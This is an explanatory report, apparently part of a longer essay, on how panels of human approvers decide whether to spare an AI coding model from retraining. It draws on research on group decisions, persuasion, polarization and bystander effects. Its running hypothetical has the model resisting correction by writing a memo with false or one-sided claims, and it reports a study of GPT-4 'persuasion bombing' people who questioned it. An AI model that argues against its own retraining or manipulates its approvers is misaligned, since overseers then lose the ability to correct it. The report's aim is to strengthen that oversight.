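Chiang and colleagues suspect that groups tend to accept the algorithm's advice when members hold weak and conflicting opinions, and reject it when one member is confident it is wrong. In one group, the first person to speak thought the case could go either way and mentioned that the algorithm predicted the defendant would commit another crime. A second pointed out that the defendant had only one earlier offence, committed as a juvenile, and the group decided against the algorithm. Groups that correctly overruled the algorithm were also more confident than individuals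 who did so (4.09 versus 3.81 on a five-point scale).

Groups used the AI's advice to break ties partly because the experiment required them to decide every case and set no default answer. Under multi-party approval, retraining is the default, so the model is retrained if the approvers disagree, and they don't need its advice to break a tie. Approvers can also vote separately.

Separate votes might have produced quite different results. If three people each independently followed wrong advice 53% of the time, all three would follow it only 15% of the time. But all three would accept correct advice only 25% of the time, so requiring unanimity would also block most good advice. A majority of the three would follow wrong advice about 55% of the time, still less than the real groups' 68%. Real errors would probably overlap, but the 68% is still a poor guide to a rule based on separate votes.

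Chiang and colleagues also looked at groups whose members thought differently. They measured this by comparing how much each member's predictions in an earlier session had depended on a defendant's race and on the seriousness of the charge. The 13 most varied groups followed the algorithm in 60% of cases, the same rate as individuals, while the other 79 groups followed it in 75%. But the varied groups were not reliably more accurate, so they may have disagreed with the algorithm more often without being better at telling when it was wrong. Chiang and colleagues warn against reading much into a comparison with so few varied groups. The differences they measured are also very different from those between an engineer who knows the test logs and a lawyer who does not.

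Several other features of the study limit what it implies for approvers. The participants were anonymous strangers who knew little about criminal justice and worked together only once. In a pilot study without the algorithm, people were right only 47.5% of the time, so the participants were poorly equipped to catch its mistakes. An approver with a reliable list of folder labels would be much better equipped to catch an AI's mistakes. The algorithm also gave only a prediction, with no reasons that a group could examine or be misled by.

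### Advice that comes with reasons

Language models do give reasons, which can both help and mislead people. In *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (2026), people answered questions, read a model's analysis and could then change their answers. Their accuracy rose from 45.7% to 57.5%, but all but one of the models also did some harm. Some people deferred to the analysis because they thought it came from an expert. Others changed their answers after the model drew attention to a particular detail, or described a bad outcome so vividly that overlooking it seemed risky. The coding model's warning that retraining would damage skills could have this last effect, making an approver think about angry customers when she should be thinking about the folders.

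Those participants decided alone. There appears to be no published experiment that compares groups with individuals when a language model gives them arguments for a wrong answer, or in which a panel decides whether the model giving the arguments should be spared correction. Natali et al. (2026), who studied how groups perform under different ways of working with AI, call this line of research "nascent".

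Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, studied the reverse arrangement, in which one person receives advice from several AI systems. They gave 348 people predictions from one, three or five systems, each right 70% of the time, with a short written explanation for each prediction. People did better with three systems than with one, but no better with five than with three. When the systems agreed, people relied on them too much. A single dissenting system reduced the pressure to conform, while wide disagreement confused people.

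If a company asks several AI reviewers to comment on the coding model's memo before any person reads it, the reviewers' agreement could pressure every human approver at once. Their agreement would be weak evidence if they had similar training. However, the participants in Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment had no human colleagues to consult, and the AI systems advising them were not defending themselves.

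### An AI that argues the other side

A devil's advocate is someone whose job is to argue against the view a group favours. People often play this role without conviction, and they may worry about annoying their colleagues. Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, gave the role to GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model that has no standing in the group to lose.

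They sorted 350 people into 120 groups for another task about reoffending. The procedure was closer to a panel of approvers than the 2023 study's was. Each person made a private prediction before seeing the algorithm's advice. The group then discussed the case, everyone made a final prediction, and the majority decided. Some groups had no advocate. The others had one of four versions, which challenged either the algorithm or the group's initial majority, and either posted three criticisms at the start or replied throughout the discussion.

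Of the four versions of the advocate, only the one that challenged the algorithm and kept replying made groups significantly more accurate than groups without an advocate. The improvement was about 0.14 on a scale standardised for the difficulty of each case (95% confidence interval 0.002 to 0.27). This evidence is weak because the result barely reached significance (*p* = 0.047) and was one of four comparisons. If none of the versions had any effect, the chance that at least one would reach significance by luck could be as high as 19%.

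The successful advocate also helped mainly with the kinds of defendant that the algorithm was trained on, where groups needed help least. Chiang and colleagues had deliberately left Black defendants with few earlier crimes out of the training data, so the algorithm was right in only 37.5% of those cases, compared with 62.5% of the others. They report no clear drop in how often groups followed the algorithm when it was wrong, which is the error that matters most in a decision to spare an AI.

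Participants who worked with this advocate made the most accurate decisions but gave the lowest ratings of their own performance and their group's teamwork. Constant objections may have improved their decisions while making them feel less competent. A company that asked its approvers which safeguard they preferred might therefore drop the most effective one.

An AI devil's advocate might be most valuable when a junior approver is reluctant to contradict a manager. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) examines how safe people feel to speak, and how satisfied they are, when an AI plays this role in groups whose members have unequal power. In a related study, *Voice for the Voiceless*, senior members had much the same experience whatever the AI's role, while junior members' experiences varied a great deal. Feeling safe to object has some value, but an approver who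 feels safe may still have missed a false claim.

### Persuasion bombing

An approver might try to test the coding model's defence by questioning the model. *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, a paper by researchers at MIT, Harvard and the University of Warwick, examines what happens when professionals do this. According to Walsh's article *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users*, from MIT's business school, the study followed 72 consultants at Boston Consulting Group who used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictional company's clothing brands deserved investment. The researchers logged all 4,339 prompts and classified the tactics in the model's replies.

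When consultants questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 tended to defend it in three stages. It first added statistics that supported its original answer. If they pressed further, it apologised, flattered them and promised to be transparent, but kept the same conclusion. After still more questions, it used a wider range of appeals to its own credibility, to logic and to its rapport with the user. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing". *Validating LLM Output?*, a summary from MIT Sloan Management Review, adds that the model sometimes flooded users with data and analysis they had not asked for. Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments suggest that this tactic could work, since most of their AI's advantage over human persuaders came from the amount of information it supplied.

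Accounts of the study differ on its size. Stackpole (2026) reports 244 consultants in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*. The figure of 72 may include only those who tried to check the model's answers.

Stephen Downes, a commentator on education and technology, objects that the study used a model from 2023 and that its business case may not have had a correct answer. He adds that, as a business student, he might also defend his approach against a professor's judgement, especially if the professor called his response "persuasion bombing". His objection matters because standing by an answer under questioning is a fault only if the answer is wrong. If the labels in the folder test really were wrong, the coding model should keep saying so, no matter how often the engineer asks.

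Walsh's account also gives no figures on how often the consultants gave in, or on whether those who challenged the model chose worse than those who didn't. Hila Lifshitz, one of the researchers, concluded that "the entire human-in-the-loop architecture is compromised", meaning the practice of having a person check an AI's output. The study supports the narrower claim that the model can respond to a challenge with more persuasion, which makes its replies a poor test of whether it is right.

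No one has tested whether several questioners would do better than one, and the answer probably depends on whether they question the AI together or separately. If three approvers question the coding model in a shared chat, each challenge may produce more arguments for all of them to read. If they use separate chats, they can compare the answers. Suppose the model tells the engineer that the permission notice was ambiguously worded, but tells the specialist that the wording was clear and the notice was in the wrong place. The contradiction would give them a reason to look at the notice. However, language models can give inconsistent reasons for a correct conclusion, and separate chats would let the model tailor its case to each approver.

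The researchers recommend checking facts outside the chat and using other AI systems as "judge agents" to criticise the model's output. A judge agent that disagreed might relieve some of the pressure to conform, as the single dissenting system did in Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment. Checking outside the chat is the better use of extra approvers, because the model cannot reply and the approvers can divide the work. In the earlier example of 37 claims, one of them false, three approvers who each checked five at random had a 35% chance of finding the false one. If they agreed to check different claims, they would cover 15 and raise the chance to 41%.

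## Does discussion among approvers correct errors or strengthen them?

Discussion can correct errors or strengthen them, depending largely on whether someone who sees the flaw in an argument can show it to the others. Approvers who have divided an AI's claims among themselves must at least tell one another what they found. If one of them can point to a record that contradicts the AI, the rest will usually be persuaded. If nobody can, discussion tends to make the group more confident in what most of its members already thought.

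### Group polarization

In 1961 James Stoner, a master's student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asked management students to advise people facing risky choices. One was an engineer who could keep a secure job or join a new company that might fail. Each student wrote down the lowest chance of the company succeeding at which the engineer should take the new job. The students then discussed the cases in groups and agreed on answers. The groups accepted more risk than their members had on average when answering alone.

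Research on conformity had led psychologists to expect groups to settle on a moderate average. Simply Psychology's *Group Polarization* explains that replications supported Stoner's basic finding that groups became riskier after discussion, but later work showed that this doesn't always happen. Groups whose members lean towards caution tend to become more cautious.

Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni extended the finding to political attitudes in 1969. The French students they studied already liked Charles de Gaulle and had a poor opinion of Americans, and discussion strengthened both attitudes. Group polarization is this tendency of discussion to move a group further in the direction its members already leaned. According to a summary by the reference publisher EBSCO, Moscovici and Zavalloni found it likely whenever people are personally involved in the subject. Approvers judging a model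 that their own company built would probably be personally involved.

One explanation for why discussion strengthens a group's existing leaning is that people compare themselves with others. An approver who thinks of herself as open-minded about the model may find that her colleagues are just as open-minded, and then move a little further in that direction to stay ahead of them. The other explanation is that members of a group that leans one way mostly know arguments for that side. Each member has heard only some of these arguments before the discussion, so everyone leaves with more reasons for the view they came with.

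Psychologists argued for years over whether the second explanation was enough. *Persuasive argumentation and social comparison as determinants of attitude polarization* defended it against critics who thought comparison supplied the motive and arguments only helped. Daniel Isenberg's 1986 meta-analysis of studies published between 1974 and 1982 found that both processes contribute and that arguments tend to have the larger effect. For approvers, this means a secret ballot would remove only part of the problem, since the arguments they hear could still be one-sided.

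Repetition adds to the effect. Brauer, Judd and Gliner (1995) varied how often group members stated their own views and heard other people's. Members' views became more extreme when they stated them repeatedly, especially in groups whose members repeated one another's arguments.

The largest demonstration comes from a study of mock juries, *Deliberating about Dollars* (2000). David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Daniel Kahneman asked more than 3,000 jury-eligible people to judge cases in which a company's conduct had hurt someone. Each person first recorded a private judgement, then joined one of about 500 six-person juries to agree on a verdict. When jurors initially favoured a light punishment, the jury usually chose a lighter one, and when they favoured a severe punishment, it usually chose a more severe one. Dollar awards mostly rose after discussion, and in 27% of juries the award was at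 least as high as the highest figure any member had written down beforehand.

The study shows that a group can reach a decision that hardly any member would have reached alone, which could also happen to approvers. It can't show that the juries became less accurate, because no correct amount of damages existed.

Suppose the coding model's memo gives seven arguments for cancelling its retraining, and the engineers who ran the folder test recorded three against. Each of three approvers will sign only if she knows at least three times as many arguments for sparing the model as against it. Each arrives at the meeting remembering two of the seven and one of the three, so all three lean slightly towards sparing the model but would refuse to sign. They all remember the same objection because it is the most obvious one, but no two remember the same argument for sparing. After the meeting, each has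 heard six arguments for and one against, and all three sign.

Nobody lied or gave in to pressure. It is sensible to change one's mind after learning new reasons if they are a fair sample of what there is to know, but these are not, because the model wrote most of them. Although counting arguments is a crude way to weigh them, the number of claims also mattered in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments.

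Discussion can reduce disagreement in a group that starts out divided. *Depolarization of attitudes in groups* reports two experiments in which 455 undergraduates discussed topics in groups containing two opposed camps. The camps moved much closer together, and the usual polarization was small by comparison. A panel might therefore be safer if at least one approver arrives with a prepared case for retraining. The two camps could still agree on a mistaken compromise, such as delaying the retraining until after the release.

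### Facts that only one approver knows

Groups also spend too much time on what everyone already knows. In a 1985 experiment, Garold Stasser and William Titus asked groups of four students to choose among three imaginary candidates for student president. When every member had all the information, 83% of the groups chose the best candidate. In other groups, each member knew the best candidate's faults but only some of his strengths. The members of each of these groups still had all the information between them, but no more than about a quarter of the groups chose him.

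In what psychologists call a hidden profile, group members can see the right answer only by putting together what each of them knows. Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) combined 65 studies of hidden profiles and found that groups mentioned far more shared facts than unshared ones. Groups with hidden profiles were about eight times less likely to find the right answer than groups in which everyone knew everything.

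A false claim about the folder labels could create a hidden profile. Suppose one approver, an engineer, knows that the trials ran on Monday, and the other, a security specialist, knows that somebody changed two labels on Tuesday. The labels in the current log look wrong, which matches the model's claim. The approvers need both facts to see that the labels were right during the trials. If they vote without talking, neither has a reason to refuse, however careful she is. If they meet, they may spend the hour discussing the memo they have both read instead of sharing what only one of them knows.

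A group can share every fact and still choose wrongly, because people tend to judge new information by whether it fits the choice they already prefer. A comparison with real groups suggests that almost half would still miss the right answer after exchanging all their information. In *How to achieve synergy in group decision making*, Schulz-Hardt and Mojzisch (2012) therefore treat the discussion of information and each member's own processing of it as separate problems, and for each they consider how intensively people work and how biased they are.

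*Uncovering hidden profiles* found that groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that talked freely, but had more personal conflict. According to the paper, the benefit may shrink when the facts favouring the right answer are harder to bring together.

### Approvers who speak in turn

If approvers announce their views one after another, the later ones may sensibly ignore their own judgement. Economists call this an information cascade. It can happen even if everyone has studied the whole log, so it doesn't depend on approvers leaving the reading to a respected colleague.

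As in the earlier calculations, suppose a bad case persuades each approver 10% of the time and a sound case 80% of the time, independently. Sound and bad cases are equally common, and an approver signs if she thinks the case is more likely sound than bad. The engineer speaks first and approves. Her approval makes a sound case eight times as likely as a bad one. The specialist has doubts, which are 4.5 times as likely if the case is bad. Together, the engineer's approval and her own doubts give odds of 8 to 4.5 that the case is sound, or 64%, so she signs. The manager realises that the specialist would have signed whatever she privately thought, so he learns nothing from her signature. He is in the same position as she was, so he signs too.

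All three approve whenever the engineer does, so 10% of bad cases get through. If they had written down their votes before anyone spoke, only 0.1% would have. Copying starts one step later if the approvers are more suspicious to begin with. For example, if only 30% of cases are sound, a specialist who has doubts refuses even after the engineer approves. But a manager who has doubts would still approve if the other two had, so three approvers protect no better than two.

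Real people seem less willing than these approvers to give up their own opinions. Burdea and Woon (2025), in *Getting it right*, found that people who saw only how others had voted treated the votes as weak evidence and relied mostly on their earlier opinions. People gave their colleagues' views more weight after a discussion. Burdea and Woon also describe an experiment by Morton and colleagues (2019), in which telling voters how opinion was divided in similar groups improved majority decisions on questions that people tended to get right and worsened them on questions that people tended to get wrong.

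### Problems that groups solve much better

The case for discussion is strongest in logic puzzles. The best known is the Wason selection task, in which four cards show A, K, 4 and 7. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and participants must say which cards they need to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Most people choose the A and the 4, or only the A. The correct answer is the A and the 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, whereas nothing behind the 4 could.

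Moshman and Geil found in 1998 that 70% to 80% of people solved the puzzle after discussing it in small groups, compared with 10% to 20% of people working alone. Trouche, Sander and Mercier, in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, call the usual pattern "truth wins", meaning one member who understands the problem can persuade all the others.

One experiment tested the effect of the argument itself by removing almost everything else from the discussion. Forty-two students in Paris solved three short problems with tempting wrong answers, and then each read a printed argument that another student had given. Students who had the wrong answer and read an argument for the right one switched 45% of the time. No student switched from the right answer to the wrong one. In later experiments with real groups, the member with the right answer nearly always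 convinced the others, even when someone else was more confident.

The wrong arguments in these experiments were honest mistakes, though, and anyone who had solved the problem had probably already seen why they were wrong. An AI trying to mislead approvers could write more convincing wrong arguments.

Groups seem to correct errors by exchanging arguments rather than just answers. *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, by Claidière, Trouche and Mercier, reports that a surprising but correct answer spread through large groups whose members could discuss it, but spread little or not at all when they could only show each other their answers. *Experts and laymen grossly underestimate the benefits of argumentation for reasoning*, by Mercier, Trouche and colleagues, reports that people underestimate this benefit. A company that sees approvers' meetings as a formality might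 therefore cut the discussion that helps them correct errors.

Discussion doesn't always lead a group to the right answer, even when there is one. Trouche and colleagues cite an experiment by Zarnoth and Sniezek (1997) in which pairs solved easy mathematics problems. When the more confident partner was right, all 24 pairs adopted that partner's answer. When the more confident partner was wrong, seven of 12 pairs still did. Aramovich and Larson (2013) found that the only person with the right answer may never mention it if she feels unsure.

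Massolo and Traversi, in *Comparing Individual and Collective Performance in Deductive Reasoning across Content Types*, found a weakness in group reasoning that is closer to the approvers' problem. They asked 115 Argentine students whether the conclusions of eight short arguments followed logically. Accuracy rose from 71% when students worked alone to 78% in groups of four or five. But on invalid arguments with believable conclusions, groups were right 44% of the time and individuals 51%, a difference that could be due to chance. When only one member had initially been right about an argument, the group adopted the right answer in 27% of cases, and most of the failures involved invalid arguments with believable conclusions.

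A defence of the coding model could take the same form: "If the labels had been wrong, the model would have failed the test. It did fail. So the labels were wrong." The conclusion may be true, but it doesn't follow, because a model that ignores permissions would also fail. An approver who sees the flaw still has to get her colleagues to care about the logic when they already find the conclusion plausible.

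In a second study, Massolo and Traversi used arguments about abortion. Groups still did better than individuals (77% versus 67%), but their answers were more consistent with following the majority than with a single correct member prevailing.

### Detecting lies

Most people are poor at detecting lies. *Group discussion improves lie detection* (Klein and Epley, 2015) found that groups of three who watched and discussed videos of people speaking did consistently better than individuals. In the first experiment, groups were right 61.7% of the time and individuals 53.6%, according to Pacific Standard's *Lie Detection Takes a Village*. When the lies had higher stakes, groups were right 53.2% of the time and individuals 48.7%, according to Medical Xpress' *New study finds group discussion improves lie detection* (2015).

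Majority voting alone would not explain these gains. If three people are each right 53.6% of the time and judge independently, their majority is right 55.4% of the time. If each is right 48.7% of the time, the majority does slightly worse than one person. Scientific American's *Lie Detection Is a Team Sport* reports that groups did better only when their members talked before reaching a conclusion.

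Other researchers have had mixed results. Frank, Paolantonio and colleagues (2004), in *Individual and small group accuracy in judging truthful and deceptive communication*, had students record private judgements of videotaped speakers and then deliberate in groups of six. As in Klein and Epley's experiments, groups were better than individuals at recognising lies, but not truths. Approvers who showed the same pattern would catch more false defences without rejecting more honest ones. McHaney and colleagues (2015) found an advantage for groups whose members already knew one another. But Park and colleagues (2000) found no advantage for groups of three to six, in a study with only two speakers, and Culhane and colleagues (2013) found none for pairs.

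Approvers would usually read the AI's case, so the closest test may be one that used written stories. Hamlin, Bolger and colleagues, in *Structured Groups Make More Accurate Veracity Judgments Than Individuals*, asked 250 people whether descriptions of holidays were true. Most participants then saw other people's verdicts and reasons before answering again, while a control group saw only a summary of the story. Accuracy across all conditions rose from 64.6% to 66.6%. The improvement over the control group fell just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.051), and seeing 13 other opinions helped no more than seeing one.

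Discussion may also help people judge false news. In *Thinking together* (Carbone, Marcatto and Ferrante, 2026), 111 students rated four news stories and then either discussed each one in threes for six minutes or wrote down their own reasoning. Discussion raised the accuracy of their ratings of false stories from 3.84 to 4.35 on a six-point scale, while writing alone produced no significant gain. Ratings of true stories did not improve and may have become slightly less accurate, so discussion might partly have made students more suspicious of all the stories. The study included only two false stories, so it can't settle whether this happened.

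None of these people could check what they were told, and they were judging human liars. An AI's text may lack whatever signs the groups picked up on.

### The effect of one dissenter

Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s help explain why an approver might not mention a flaw she has seen. He asked people which of three lines was as long as a fourth, an easy question, after several actors had given the same wrong answer. People went along with the actors about a third of the time. When one actor gave the right answer, people went along with the majority about a quarter as often. They also disagreed with the majority more readily when one actor gave a different wrong answer.

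The first objection on a panel therefore matters most. A manager who privately doubts the memo is much more likely to say so once the specialist has questioned any part of it. But Asch's participants could see the right answer for themselves, whereas approvers who find the memo's argument convincing have no private doubts for a dissenter to draw out.

### What kind of argument an AI would make

The psychologist Patrick Laughlin arranged group problems on a scale from those with an answer that people can demonstrate, such as the card puzzle, to matters of judgement, such as the right amount of damages. The easier an answer is to demonstrate, the fewer members need to be right at first for the group to be right in the end. Demonstration requires members who share enough background to recognise a correct answer, and someone with the ability, motivation and time to explain it.

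An AI's plea against correction would usually contain several kinds of claim. Discussion should help with the claim about the folder labels, as long as one approver checks the saved list. Whether the permission notice was ambiguous is partly a matter of judgement, and approvers who like the model could persuade one another that it was. Nobody at the meeting can settle whether the warning about damaged skills is right, so on that claim the approvers resemble the mock jurors more than the puzzle-solvers. A memo can leave out damaging trials without containing a false sentence, and discussion can expose the omission only if somebody present knows about those trials.

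A model arguing to be spared would do best to rely on claims that approvers can't disprove during their discussion, so it helps approvers to make its claims easier to test. For example, the company could retrain a copy of the coding model and measure its skills. This would take time, but one approver could then show the others a result instead of offering an opinion.

### Judging first or talking first

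Burdea and Woon tested how discussion affects majority votes by asking 250 students in Pittsburgh, in groups of five, to judge whether statements about politics and history were true. Some groups voted without any contact, while others could first exchange text messages for up to three minutes. Burdea and Woon called a statement easy if more than 60% of people judged it correctly beforehand, and hard if fewer than 40% did.

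| Statements | Individual votes correct, no chat | Group decisions correct, no chat | Individual votes correct, after chat | Group decisions correct, after chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 77% | 92% | 81% | 83% |
| Medium | 52% | 52% | 57% | 56% |
| Hard | 33% | 22% | 44% | 44% |

Chat made individual votes more accurate on all three kinds of statement, but it made group decisions on the easy ones less accurate. If five people are each right 81% of the time and vote independently, their majority is right about 95% of the time. After a chat, the groups of five were right only 83% of the time, about as often as one person voting, because members who had talked tended to make the same mistakes.

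This was an improvement on hard statements, where majority voting makes results worse. The strong bad cases in the earlier calculations are like hard statements, and the weak ones are like easy statements. Discussion before voting might therefore help against an AI's best arguments but lose some of the protection that separate votes give against its weaker ones.

The effect of discussion also depends on how many approvals are required. Suppose an AI's case contains a flaw that each of three approvers independently has a 40% chance of noticing, and that anyone who misses it wants to sign. If they discuss the case and only one has noticed the flaw, that person might always convince the others, as in the logic puzzles, or might convince them only 27% of the time and otherwise give way, as in Massolo and Traversi's groups. Suppose also that two who notice it always convince the third. The table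 shows how often the panel wrongly spares the AI.

| How the approvers decide | All three must agree | Any two of three |
|---|---|---|
| Separate votes | 22% | 65% |
| Discussion, one who noticed the flaw always convinces the others | 22% | 22% |
| Discussion, she convinces them 27% of the time and otherwise gives way | 53% | 53% |

Under a two-of-three rule, discussion helps in both cases, because an approver who notices the flaw alone would otherwise be outvoted. If all three must agree, she can stop the decision without convincing anyone, so discussion can only weaken her refusal. Discussion can still help under unanimity by correcting mistaken objections. In the earlier example, three separate votes spare only 51% of deserving models, but this would rise to 90% if the other two approvers always persuaded a single mistaken objector. Discussion may also reveal flaws that nobody could have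 noticed alone, such as the label that somebody changed on Tuesday.

Approvers can get some of both benefits by judging separately before they talk. If they write down their reasons first, an unsure approver's objection reaches the meeting even if she might otherwise have kept quiet. A cascade is also less likely to affect those reasons, because she wrote them before hearing anyone else. Frank and colleagues' groups worked in roughly this order and detected more lies than individuals did. But none of these experiments directly compared all three orders, so the case for this one is mostly inferred from evidence about its parts.

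Recording a private opinion before discussion is probably not enough to stop approvers' votes from moving together. Burdea and Woon's participants all recorded one before they chatted, but they did not show one another what they wrote or why, and their votes still moved together. Claidière and colleagues' results suggest that approvers should exchange their reasons, since answers alone do little to spread a correct but surprising view. Keeping the first votes hidden until everyone has read the reasons would also make it harder to follow the majority.

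Judging before the meeting may also lead an approver to dismiss a colleague's fact because it doesn't fit the verdict she has committed to, which is one of the ways groups fail at hidden profiles. The company could ask approvers to write down only what they noticed and give their verdicts after the meeting, but it would then have no record of how many would have refused on their own.

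## Does sharing a decision weaken each approver's sense of responsibility?

Sharing a decision usually makes each person less likely to act on a problem, although the chance that at least one of them acts may still be high. Approvers can write down what they notice before they meet, but this helps only if they have looked for problems, and having colleagues gives each of them reasons not to look.

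An approver might feel less responsible because three people would share any blame for wrongly sparing the coding model. She might put in less effort because two colleagues are reading the same log. Or she might believe her vote won't change the outcome. These effects often occur together but can occur separately. A specialist may feel fully responsible for the decision and still skip the log, trusting the engineer to have read it. A manager may read every line, find a flaw, and sign anyway because he expects the others to outvote him.

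### The seizure experiment

After a man murdered Kitty Genovese in New York in 1964, the press reported, in an account that later research has questioned, that 38 neighbours had watched without helping. The report led the psychologists Darley and Latané to test whether the number of witnesses could itself explain why nobody acted (*Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, 1968). They put each student alone in a small room to discuss college life over an intercom with other students, whose voices were all recordings. One recorded speaker mentioned that he was prone to seizures, and later he began to stammer, choke and beg for help. Only one microphone worked at a time, so the student couldn't find out what anyone else was doing.

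The experimenters varied how many people the student thought were listening. The first column of percentages below shows the share of students who reported the seizure before the victim's voice cut out. The other two use Darley and Latané's method to calculate what real groups would do if each listener acted independently. If each of *n* listeners helps with probability *P*, the chance that at least one helps is 1 − (1 − *P*)ⁿ, and the chance that all of them help is *P*ⁿ.

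| Listeners, including the student | Students who reported in time | Chance that at least one listener would | Chance that every listener would |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| 2 | 62% | 86% | 38% |
| 5 | 31% | 84% | 0.3% |

The victim was about as likely to get help in time from five listeners as from one, because having more possible helpers made up for each one's reluctance. He would have waited longer, though. After 45 seconds, about half of the students who thought they were alone had acted, but none of those who thought four others were listening had.

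The experiment was small, with only 13 students in the smallest groups and 13 in the largest. Students in the larger groups knew that others were listening but said afterwards that it had made no difference to them, so asking approvers whether they rely on one another may not reveal whether they do. Many of the students who never reported the seizure had trembling hands and asked whether the victim was all right. Darley and Latané thought these students were still trying to decide what to do, rather than indifferent.

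How much this matters depends on how many approvers have to be vigilant. If all of them must agree to spare a model, one who finds the flaw and refuses is enough to stop it, just as one student was enough to fetch help. At the rates in the seizure experiment, five approvers would protect about as well as one deciding alone. If any two of five can spare the model, at least four have to refuse to stop it, which would happen only 3.5% of the time at a rate of 31% each.

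Dividing up the checking also makes the company depend on every approver. Suppose one approver checks the folder labels, another the permission notice and a third the warning about damaged skills. Together they can cover more of the memo, but each claim has only one checker. If each approver has a 62% chance of doing her share, all three claims get checked only 24% of the time. At least one approver will almost certainly check her claim, but the false claim may be one assigned to someone who didn't.

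### What later research changed

The main finding of the seizure experiment has held up, but the size of the effect varies a good deal with the situation. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) combined 105 results from more than 7,700 participants and found that the presence of others reduced helping by an average of 0.35 of a standard deviation. If helpfulness follows a bell curve, a person who is alone would be more helpful than a person in a group about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

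The bystander effect was weaker when the situation seemed dangerous, when the bystanders weren't strangers, and when they were free to react naturally instead of acting out a passive role. Fischer and colleagues suggest that people help more in dangerous situations because they recognise the danger quickly. Approvers know each other as colleagues, which should weaken the effect. But a memo about mislabelled folders doesn't look like an emergency, so an approver has to discover the problem before she can feel responsible for it.

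*Would I be Helped?*, by Philpot, Liebst and colleagues, examined surveillance footage of 219 arguments and fights in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster, England. At least one bystander tried to calm the conflict or help a victim in 90.9% of them, and each extra bystander raised the odds that someone would intervene by about 10%. On average, though, fewer than four of the roughly 16 bystanders present stepped in.

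The footage can't show whether those bystanders would have been more willing to step in alone. Philpot and colleagues also counted small acts, such as an open-handed calming gesture, as interventions, and all the videos came from busy city centres. Still, the study corrects the popular belief that crowds leave victims without help. Stalder reached a similar conclusion by reanalysing older experiments. When bystanders could not communicate freely, a victim was more likely to get help from a group than from one person, and from a larger group than a smaller one, but group size made no difference when they could communicate fully. This is another reason to have approvers review a case separately before they discuss it, since someone who sees colleagues looking relaxed may conclude that nothing is wrong.

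The effect on each person persists even when people decide separately. In an experiment described in PsyPost's *Gratitude makes people more helpful but it doesn’t overcome the bystander effect*, people chose whether to give up points to help someone, without seeing what others chose. They helped less often as the number of potential helpers rose from one to three to five. Inducing gratitude made people more generous, but they still helped less often in the larger groups.

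### When one vote seems not to matter

An approver who refuses to spare the model may not know whether her refusal will stop it from being spared, because her colleagues might be able to approve without her, whereas a bystander who helps knows that the victim will get help. Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, tested how people behave when they doubt that their choice will decide the outcome.

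In one experiment, 252 people, mostly students, chose between €10 and the life of a healthy mouse. If a participant took the money, the mouse would be gassed, and everyone saw a video of how that happened. The mice were surplus laboratory animals that would all have died without the experiment, as participants learned afterwards. Some participants decided alone, each about one mouse. The others decided in groups of eight about eight mice, without knowing what the rest of the group chose. If even one member took the money, all eight mice died.

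Of those deciding alone, 46.0% took the money, compared with 58.6% of those in groups (*p* = 0.04). Every mouse in every group died, mostly because all eight members had to refuse the money to save them. Even if group members had been as willing to refuse as people deciding alone, a group would have saved its mice less than 1% of the time. The difference in individual choices is therefore better evidence of how groups affect people.

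The reasoning behind that change is simple. Let *c* be how bad the deaths seem to a participant, measured in units of the €10, and let *p* be her estimate of the chance that the other seven will all refuse. Giving up the money saves the mice only with probability *p*, so if she cares only about consequences she takes it whenever

*p* × *c* ≤ 1.

Suppose the deaths seem as bad to her as losing €40, so *c* is 4. Alone, she is certain to be decisive (*p* = 1) and refuses. With the same values, in a group where she thinks there is a 20% chance that everyone else will refuse, *p* × *c* is 0.8 and she takes the money.

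Participants who thought they were less likely to be decisive took the money more often, which fits this account. About half of participants put their chance of being decisive above 10%. But only 41.4% of participants refused, so the true chance that seven others would all refuse was about 0.2%. Falk and colleagues therefore expected behaviour to get worse as people learned how little their choice mattered. A second experiment, in which people could keep €10 or have €15 go to a children's cancer charity, supports this. People in groups chose more selfishly the second time they played, while people deciding alone did not change on average. When group members chose one after another, hardly anyone gave up the money once they knew someone before them had taken it.

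A company where any one of eight managers can spare a model has much the same rule as the mouse experiment. A manager who would refuse if the decision were hers alone may sign because she expects somebody else to sign anyway. Majority rules create a milder version of the problem. If two of three approvers are enough and the specialist thinks each of her colleagues is independently 90% likely to sign, there is an 81% chance that both will sign, in which case her refusal would annoy them without changing the outcome.

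If approval must be unanimous, she can't excuse herself this way, because her refusal sends the model to retraining whatever the others do. The earlier calculations left out this advantage of unanimity because they treated each approver's willingness to refuse as fixed.

### Why unanimity does not remove the incentive to skip the check

Even an approver with a guaranteed veto may hope that someone else will look for a reason to reject the decision. Psychologists call reduced effort in groups social loafing. In a 1979 experiment, Latané, Kipling Williams and Stephen Harkins asked people to clap and shout as loudly as they could. Each person made less noise when they believed that others were clapping and shouting too.

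People can also reduce their effort for sensible reasons. Suppose that checking the coding model's memo properly takes one day and exposes any false claim. An approver thinks there is a 30% chance that the memo is false, and she would give ten days' work to prevent a wrongful sparing. If she is the only approver, checking is worth three days to her (0.3 × 10) and takes one, so she checks. If two colleagues must also approve, and each has a 50% chance of checking, her own check matters only in the 25% of cases where neither colleague checks. Its value to her falls to three-quarters of a day (0.25 × 3), less than the day it takes, so she skips it and signs.

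Her colleagues can make the same calculation. None of the three has a reason to change how often they check when each checks about 42% of the time, because checking and not checking then leave each of them equally well off. A single approver would always check, but with three, nobody checks in 19% of cases. That share is 11% with two approvers and 25% with five. Game theorists call this a volunteer's dilemma.

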